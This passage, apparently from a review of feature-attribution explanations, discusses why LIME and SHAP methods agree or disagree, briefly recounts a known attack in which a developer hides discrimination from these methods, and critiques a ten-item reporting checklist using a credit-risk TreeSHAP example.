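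Agreement between explanation methods can also result from deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP, both of which run the model on unrealistic combinations of features. A dishonest developer can train a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on these artificial inputs. Both methods would then indicate that a protected characteristic plays no part in the model's decisions, even though it affects the decisions about real applicants.

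Disagreement between explanations does not prove that one is unfaithful, as Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?*. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that explanations of ChatGPT's predictions disagreed strongly even when they scored about equally well on tests of faithfulness.

Ragodos and colleagues found that when equally accurate models had similar explanations, those explanations tended to be closer to the true structure of the data (correlations between 0.22 and 0.79). Such agreement is some evidence about the data, but it cannot show that an explanation is faithful to any one model.

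Training a model so that explanation methods agree does make the choice of method matter less. A developer who does this should still test the new model by changing its inputs, and compare its accuracy with that of an additive model, which needs no such training.

### What to report about an existing model

Many people have to explain a model they cannot replace. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions and illustrate it with a boosted tree model of credit risk. They do not present the checklist as an agreed standard.

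| What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| What counts as a feature | 14 columns of the dataset |
| The baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| The rule for removing features | Interventional |
| The path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP |
| The properties the method guarantees | Completeness and six others |
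| Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| The result of a randomisation test | Passed, with a similarity below 0.1 |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under random noise |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example itself is incomplete. It gives the output as a probability, but the fast, exact form of TreeSHAP explains a boosted classifier's raw total, so the report should state which scale the scores use. The scores may be exact for the chosen 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would give slightly different ones. The checklist also requires at least one measure of stability, and the example includes only a measure of faithfulness.

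Sarpong and Commey recommend that when two methods disagree, the analyst check that both explain the same output and use the same features, then compare their baselines and removal rules. The analyst should also repeat each calculation with more samples to estimate its error. A difference is a real disagreement between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

Two additions to the checklist would address problems it covers only partly. The developer could retrain the model and report how often the top features change, which would show whether a ranking depends on chance. For a stacked ensemble, the developer should also specify whether the scores describe a base model, the meta-model or the whole pipeline.
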